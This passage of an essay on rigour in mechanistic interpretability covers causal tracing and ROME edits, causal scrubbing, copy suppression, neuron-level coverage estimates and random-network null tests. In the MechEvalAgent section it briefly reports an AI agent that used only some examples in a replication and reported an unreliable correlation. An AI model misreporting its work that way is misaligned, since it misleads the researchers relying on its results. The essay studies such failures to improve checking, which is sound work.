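Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that token came from the blocks of neurons (6.6 points at their peak), and little came from attention (1.6). Meng and colleagues concluded that blocks of neurons in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

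To test this, they changed facts by editing the weights of one block. Their method, called ROME, treats a weight matrix W as a memory in which a key k, here the list of numbers for "Space Needle", retrieves a value. To make the model answer "Paris", they first found a value v that produces that answer, and then changed the matrix:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. C describes how keys usually vary, and including it means the edit disturbs other stored facts only slightly. The edits worked best at the subject's last token, and carried over best to reworded questions around layer 18. Meng and colleagues saw this agreement with the tracing results as confirmation that they had found where the facts were stored.

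But they had compared averages, which can agree even when tracing gives the wrong layer for every fact. Suppose tracing points to layer 3 for one fact and layer 9 for another, while layer 6 is the best place to edit both. Both averages are then layer 6. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) therefore tested the prediction fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits at a given layer should work better for facts with a strong tracing effect there.

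They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already completed correctly. For each fact they edited one layer at a time, at nine different layers, and calculated two scores:

tracing effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p original − p noised)

edit success = (p after edit − p before edit) / (1 − p before edit)

The tracing effect uses the probability of the true answer, and edit success uses the probability of the new, false one. For example, if noise lowers "Seattle" from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring a layer brings it back to 0.5, the tracing effect is 0.5. If an edit raises "Paris" from 0.2 to 0.8, its success is 0.75.

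At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, well outside the range that the editing methods use, but the edits still worked.

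One weakness of this test is that nearly every edit succeeded. Average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues partly address this by using other measures of success, a second model, a second dataset and three more editing methods. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. On average across these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation. That left more for tracing to explain, yet it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task copied causal tracing almost exactly, by forcing the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name.

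### Replies to the fact-location test

Hase and colleagues still see value in causal tracing. In their view, it shows where a model carries information about a fact, which is a different question from where to intervene. They point out that tracing revealed the role of the subject's last token, and that ROME works better on average there than at other tokens. Their result also partly fits the original paper. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well, so editing one middle layer should work about as well as editing another. But the conjecture doesn't cover the successful edits outside the middle layers.

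Makelov and colleagues show that an edit like ROME's can work by activating a dormant pathway in a block of neurons, whether or not the block stores the fact. This mechanism fits the results of Hase and colleagues, and it undermines the use of successful edits as evidence of where a fact is stored.

Comparing the located site with random ones can also fail as a safeguard. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated an earlier experiment that had located truthfulness in 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads. With the original editing method, the 16 heads beat random sets of heads by a margin that chance would almost never produce. Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set, and many random sets did as well as the located heads. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that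 head alone made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning did. The first comparison measured how well one editing method suited the heads, not where the model represents truthfulness.

Other researchers have found that location does help with removing knowledge. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), choosing components by hand did the least damage to the model's other abilities when researchers edited facts about athletes. On the facts Meng and colleagues collected, the methods hardly differed in how much general knowledge the model lost. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compares located components with random sets of the same size. Altering the located ones generally caused a larger drop on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, but the advantage became less clear as researchers altered more of the model. So location can matter for editing, depending on how researchers find it and what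 they want to change, though causal tracing still failed the test Hase and colleagues set.

The study by Hase and colleagues shows what a held-out test can add, although they don't describe it as preregistered. Meng and colleagues had already published their account, so nobody could adjust it to fit the new results. The test also used a pattern across individual facts that was not visible in the averages.

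### Judging research by running its code

A plan is useful only if someone compares it with what the researchers did. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a program that automates this comparison. Its AI agents read a study's plan, report, code and data, check whether the code follows the plan and supports the conclusions, rerun the experiments, and test the findings on new inputs or another model. Comparing the plan with the code can reveal when researchers quietly replaced the intended method with one that gave better results.

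The team tried the program on 30 pieces of interpretability research. AI agents had produced 20 of them, ten replicating known work and ten answering open questions, and people had written the other ten. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility problem, and 80% had at least one coherence problem, such as a conclusion that the results didn't support. In one replication, an AI agent had used only some of the examples and reported a correlation of 0.66 between its proposed circuit and the model. Rerunning the experiment gave 0.72, so the first figure was unreliable even though the rerun favoured the circuit.

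MechEvalAgent agreed with human judges on over 80% of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 problems that people found, and 51 that they had missed. Versions of the program that read only the report, or read the code but couldn't run it, agreed with people about 45% of the time on average. The human judges were three of the paper's authors, and each study had only one judge, so these figures need some caution. The program also marked a study as failing a check if the study failed it in any of three runs. Two thirds of the studies came from AI agents, so we can't use the high failure rates to estimate how often published papers by people would fail.

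Running the code can't catch every mistake either. It would have reproduced the successful edits that Meng and colleagues reported, because their results were correct and only the inference about location was doubtful. The generalisation tests are more likely to catch such a mistake, but only if someone thinks of the right prediction to test.

AI agents can also write down predictions as they work. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built a system that must state which result would support or refute its hypothesis before it runs an intervention. If the result refutes the hypothesis, the system proposes another. On 84 small transformers with known circuits, the best of four language models assigned the right type of role to 79% of the components. The stronger models usually started from reasonable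 hypotheses, and more of the failures came from incomplete test plans, code errors and unresolved hypotheses. A system that keeps proposing hypotheses until one passes may accept a wrong one by luck, so the last hypothesis should be tested again on inputs the system hasn't used.

### Objections to preregistration

Some researchers object, correctly, that exploration can't be registered, and Olah and Jermyn's defence of qualitative work gives good reasons to explore without a fixed measure. But researchers don't need to register exploration. They only have to say which results came from it, as Jiang and Zhang did in their appendix, and test the important ones on new data before relying on them. If a journal accepted only registered results, the second set of Mamba heads might never have been published, which would be a loss.

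A more serious objection is that interpretability experiments are quick enough to run before registering. A psychologist who registers a study usually still has to recruit the participants, but an interpretability researcher can download a model, run the test in an afternoon and then register the prediction that came true. The registration date would not reveal that the test came first. Even the large Mamba grid took only about 170 hours of computing, nearly all of it on one consumer graphics card.

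The best answer is to predict something the researcher can't yet see. Casper's predictions about Anthropic's paper were credible because Anthropic hadn't yet published it. A team could register a prediction about a model that its developer hasn't released, or ask another group to write the test prompts and keep them secret. Tests that take few resources are also easier for outsiders to repeat on models of their own choice. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the developer would have to run the test on prompts that outsiders supply.

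Preregistration also can't fix a bad measure. Suppose Meng and colleagues had registered the prediction that edits at layer 6 of GPT-J would succeed at least 90% of the time. The edits would have passed with 99% success, but so would edits at almost every other layer. A better plan would require edits at the layer identified for each fact to outperform edits at other layers. Wang and Veitch's result shows that even a comparison with random sites can mislead if the editing method is weak.

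Researchers should therefore test the measure before they register it, ideally on a network where they know the right answer. *LACUNA* (2026) provides such a test for methods that try to locate knowledge in a model. It explains that checking one location method against another would be circular, because agreement doesn't show that either is right. McCann built a similar, smaller test using a decoy, a copy of the bracket-checking network with altered output weights. The mismatch in outputs was 977 times as large for the decoy as for the real network, so that measure can detect a large error. A decoy that differed only slightly from the real network would be a harder test.

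## Measuring coverage and testing against random networks

An explanation can pass a preregistered test and still account for very little. Coverage can mean how much of one component's behaviour an explanation accounts for, what share of a network's components researchers can explain, or how many models a finding holds in. A study may do well on one of these and badly on the others, so readers need to know what a reported percentage is a percentage of.

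### Causal scrubbing

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) proposes a general way to score an explanation. Any explanation implies that some activations are interchangeable because they represent the same thing. Causal scrubbing swaps as many of them as the explanation allows and measures how much worse the network performs.

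Suppose a network reads three numbers. The explanation is that part A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B does the same for the second number, part D records whether either check succeeded, and part C doesn't matter. A researcher runs the network on (5, 6, 7) and wants to borrow activations from a run on (8, 0, 4):

- A's activation can be swapped in, because 5 and 8 both exceed 3.
- B's can't, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 doesn't.
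- D's can, because each input has at least one number above 3 in the first two places.
- C's can come from any input at all.

The full method starts at the output and works backwards, making many such swaps at once with randomly chosen inputs. Researchers then calculate

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

The original loss is the network's loss before the swaps, and the scrubbed loss is its loss after them. The shuffled loss is the network's loss when researchers shuffle the correct answers so they no longer match the questions.

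In an invented example, a network that answers yes-or-no questions has an original loss of 0.1, a shuffled loss of 4.1 and a scrubbed loss of 1.1. The explanation recovers 3.0 of a possible 4.0, or 75%. But if half of the correct answers are "yes", a program that always gives "yes" and "no" equal probability has a loss of 0.69, which is better than 1.1. The 75% looks high because it is measured from the shuffled loss, and a confident network scored against shuffled answers does far worse than the equal-probability program.

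One explanation of a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced recovered 72% of the loss. But the scrubbed network's loss was 1.22, which is worse than the 0.57 it would get by always giving a 26% chance that the brackets balance, the true share. So the 72% doesn't mean that only 28% of the behaviour is left to explain. The explanation may still be informative, because the network is so confident that each bad swap raises the loss a lot, and lowering its confidence might reduce the scrubbed loss considerably.

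A vague explanation can also score well because it rules out very little. "The output depends on the input" permits no swaps that would hurt the model's performance, so it recovers 100% of the loss. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with a broad explanation, making it more specific, and watching how the score changes. In the *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, an account close to the one by Olsson and colleagues recovered only 35% of the loss in a two-layer model. A slightly more general account recovered 89%, but it also ruled out less.

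A false explanation can still pass scrubbing. For example, a network might have to guess a random-looking digit, 0 or 1. It scores 2 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one on easy questions, 10 or −20 on hard questions, and 0 whenever it answers "I don't know". A network that can't work out the digit does best by guessing on easy questions and declining hard ones, which scores 0.25 points on average if the two kinds are equally common. If a researcher claims that this network can work out the digit on hard questions, scrubbing replaces each hard question with one for which the claim predicts the same output. Half the time, the replacement is an easy question on which the network guessed that digit, so the scrubbed network answers the hard question correctly. It averages about 2.6 points, ten times the original network's score. Chan and colleagues state that they can't guarantee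 that an explanation that passes is a good one.

### One head, 76.9% explained

The best-known coverage figure for a single component belongs to one of the two negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had seen this head lower the score of the right name, and guessed that it helps GPT-2 Small to hedge. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the same head on ordinary web text. They found that it mostly stops the model from repeating words:

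1. The model reads "All's fair in love and", and its earlier layers predict "love", because that word has already appeared.
2. The head detects this prediction and attends back to "love".
3. It lowers the score of "love", which leaves room for "war".

To measure how much of the head's effect this accounts for, the team removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They let it draw only on the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most expected to come next, and from each of those it could only lower that token's own score. They then calculated

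effect explained = 1 − (change with only copy suppression left / change with the head removed)

Here "change" is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move from their original values. If removing the head changed the predictions by 0.100 and leaving only copy suppression changed them by 0.023, the explanation would cover 77% of the effect. The measured figure was 76.9%, and it rose to 88.1% on the 1% of text where the head mattered most. Restricting only which tokens the head attends to preserved 95.2% of its effect, while restricting only its output preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained effect comes from the output.

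This result is better evidence than a faithfulness score on templates, because it is measured as a fraction of the head's direct effect on ordinary text. It also explains why studies of narrow tasks kept finding heads that favoured the wrong answer, since what looked like an error in each task was one instance of a more general behaviour.

But the restricted head still used its own attention strengths, and McDougall and colleagues say they don't explain exactly when copy suppression happens or how strong it is. The 76.9% is therefore the share of the effect that fits the description, and someone with only the description could predict less of it. A stricter test, which also limited the signal that determines where the head attends, preserved less of the effect. The team found that the head makes the model less overconfident, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' guess, but left open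 whether that is why such heads form.

### How many neurons make sense?

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, and a close study of one does not show how many of the other 143 have a main function. Until recently, estimates of the share of interpretable neurons in language models were low. The median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small transformer scored 0 for interpretability, and about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the loosest measure in OpenAI's labelling project.

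Nick Cammarata, who started that project and had earlier sorted the curve images by hand, now gives a very different figure in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

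The essay also withdraws a famous example. *Zoom In* had shown a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and researchers took this circuit as evidence of superposition. Cammarata now thinks that nothing later in the network uses that combination, and calls the circuit "the only one I ever saw". For six years, this single example helped persuade researchers that networks mix unrelated concepts arbitrarily. It made networks look too hard to understand, whereas critics of cherry-picking usually worry that tidy examples make them look too easy.

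The 90% comes from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits. Cammarata explains that the figure depends on how weak an activation must be before the auditor ignores it, and on what the auditor counts as one job. For example, one neuron detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as one job that was later extended, but a stricter auditor might count two.

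Someone who looks hard enough for a link between two meanings will often find one. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs until Cammarata noticed that it often detects that "boat" is the next word. That explanation may well be right, but if auditors recheck only the neurons that seem messy, the share judged to have one main job can only go up. The estimate of that share needs a baseline, such as how often the same auditor would find "one main job" in passages taken from two unrelated neurons.

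The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more that outsiders can check. It studies another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This partly answers the complaint that labels cover only the strongest activations, because the weak ones seem to matter little. But the 2.9% increase is an average, which can hide heavy damage to a few tasks, as with the bed neuron.

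AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would activate in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy alternative because it rarely contains near misses, as EleutherAI pointed out about the "don't stop" neuron. In a harder test, a model used the descriptions to simulate the strong activations of a neuron that had been removed. This undid 73% of the maximum damage that such a simulation could repair.

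Total coverage is the share of a network's components that have been described, multiplied by the share of each component's behavior that its description explains. If researchers described 90% of a network's neurons, and each description accounted for 70% of what its neuron does, they would have explained 63% of what the neurons do, assuming all neurons mattered equally. They would still know little about how the neurons work together.

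Anthropic's estimate, published the same month, is based on what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. This neuron activates on two unrelated subjects but has only one effect on the output. The 1% is also a share of cases, not neurons, so it can't confirm Cammarata's 90%.

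In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, the denominator changes again. The study asked how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, and tested 23 open models:

| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed per token | Number needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 37.9% | About 14,000 |
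| 27 billion parameters | 21.5% | About 286,000 |

Larger models therefore look cleaner when measured by share of neurons, but explaining one token means reading about twenty times as many neurons. The figure for Goodfire's own model also depends on which experts are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept about 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, but left untouched one expert that is always on. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% claim, but has not yet published it.

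Coverage also depends on the text used to measure it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that researchers wanted to interpret language models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron that does one thing on ordinary web text may do another on the unusual prompts that worry people most. Bolukbasi and colleagues saw labels change even between collections of ordinary English, so an audit of 90% of neurons on one kind of text may cover much less of what the model can do.

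### Which models does a finding cover?

A pollster can list the voters in a country and sample them, but nobody can list all possible language models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers therefore need to say which part of a finding they expect other models to share. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence:

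| Correspondence | What such a claim might be for induction heads |
|---|---|
| Functional | Other models have heads that continue repeated random text |
| Developmental | The heads appear after a similar amount of training |
| Positional | They sit at a similar depth in the network |
| Relational | They work with an earlier head that attends to the previous token |
| Configurational | Their weights occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights |

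Trott thinks induction heads meet the first four, which helps explain why they were so useful to theorists. The scheme also makes some earlier disagreements easier to state. For example, the claim that a model chooses its rhyme at the line break is positional. It failed in most open models, but those models could still plan ahead, which is a functional claim.

To try out the scheme, Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each that differed only in random seed. These heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, and somewhat earlier in the larger models. A single curve for all the models explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the previous token. The heads' position in the network varied much more than their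 timing, even between runs of the same size.

A researcher who finds such a head in one copy of Pythia can therefore say roughly when it will form in another, but not where. These models share a design and training data, so they are about as alike as separately trained models can be. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they do with the information.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard software flagged activity in parts of its brain as related to the photographs. The software tested a great many small regions separately, and the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, so some regions appeared statistically significant by chance.

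*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs the same kind of check. Researchers should run their whole analysis on a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism, and see whether they still get an explanation. The paper's example is the language model BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. When this model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, several patterns in its activations tracked whether a review was positive closely enough to pass the usual test of significance. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations, also identified positive reviews better than chance.

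Correcting for the number of tests should remove the first result, but not the second. The words of a review contain a lot of information about whether it is positive, and random layers scramble that information without destroying it. Autoencoders find sensible-looking features in random transformers for much the same reason. The probe's accuracy isn't due to chance, but it doesn't show that the network has learned to recognise opinions.

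The proposed remedy is to run the method on the trained network and on B random ones, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the networks compared. With 20 random networks there are 21 ranks, so it would rank first by chance 1 time in 21. If it outscores all 20, p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random network matches its score, p is 2/21, or 0.095, which is above the threshold. With 100 random networks, p can be as low as 1/101, or 0.0099.

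The paper applies this test, with 100 random networks each time, to three findings of the kind researchers often report:

- **Opinions in film reviews.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none could be told apart from probes on random networks.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat guessing.
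- **Places on a map.** Here the null model kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer, and randomised only the layers. The embeddings of place names alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end.

If a probe fails the test, its results can't show that training put the information there or, in the map example, that the layers added to what the embeddings already contained. The information may still be present. Researchers can choose other null models for other questions, such as a network with one block randomised or a checkpoint from early in training. According to the paper, many of these take little computing and need no retraining.

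### Why beating a random network is a low bar

The paper itself calls this test "a low bar". A random network lacks everything that training produces, so almost any explanation that captures something the trained network learned will pass. If a neuron responds to fur, the label "dog detector" would probably fit it far better than it fits neurons in a random network, but the label would still be wrong. Similarly, the indirect-object circuit easily beat random circuits but failed the stricter tests by Shi and colleagues.

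A stricter null model would be a trained network that lacks only the mechanism in question. Olsson and colleagues' one-layer transformers are an example, since they learn a good deal about language but can't build induction heads in the usual way. If a claim about induction heads fits these models as well as it fits models that have induction heads, it must describe something else.

Comparison with a null model can't determine which explanation is right when several fit the trained network, a problem that Méloux and colleagues had shown with XOR. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a smaller example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either contains a 1. The circuit with only A reproduces the network perfectly, and so does the circuit with only B. They are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help. When the input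 is 0 and A is set to 1 by hand, the network outputs 1, which the circuit with only B fails to predict. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both A and B predicts both results, which shows the researcher that the network has a spare pathway.

The paper exempts exploratory work from its demands because such work is meant to suggest hypotheses, not test them. Olah and Jermyn could accept that. But a finding can start as exploration and become accepted as fact without anyone testing it, as the car-and-dog circuit did. If the team that made the finding didn't run the comparison, the first team to build on it should.
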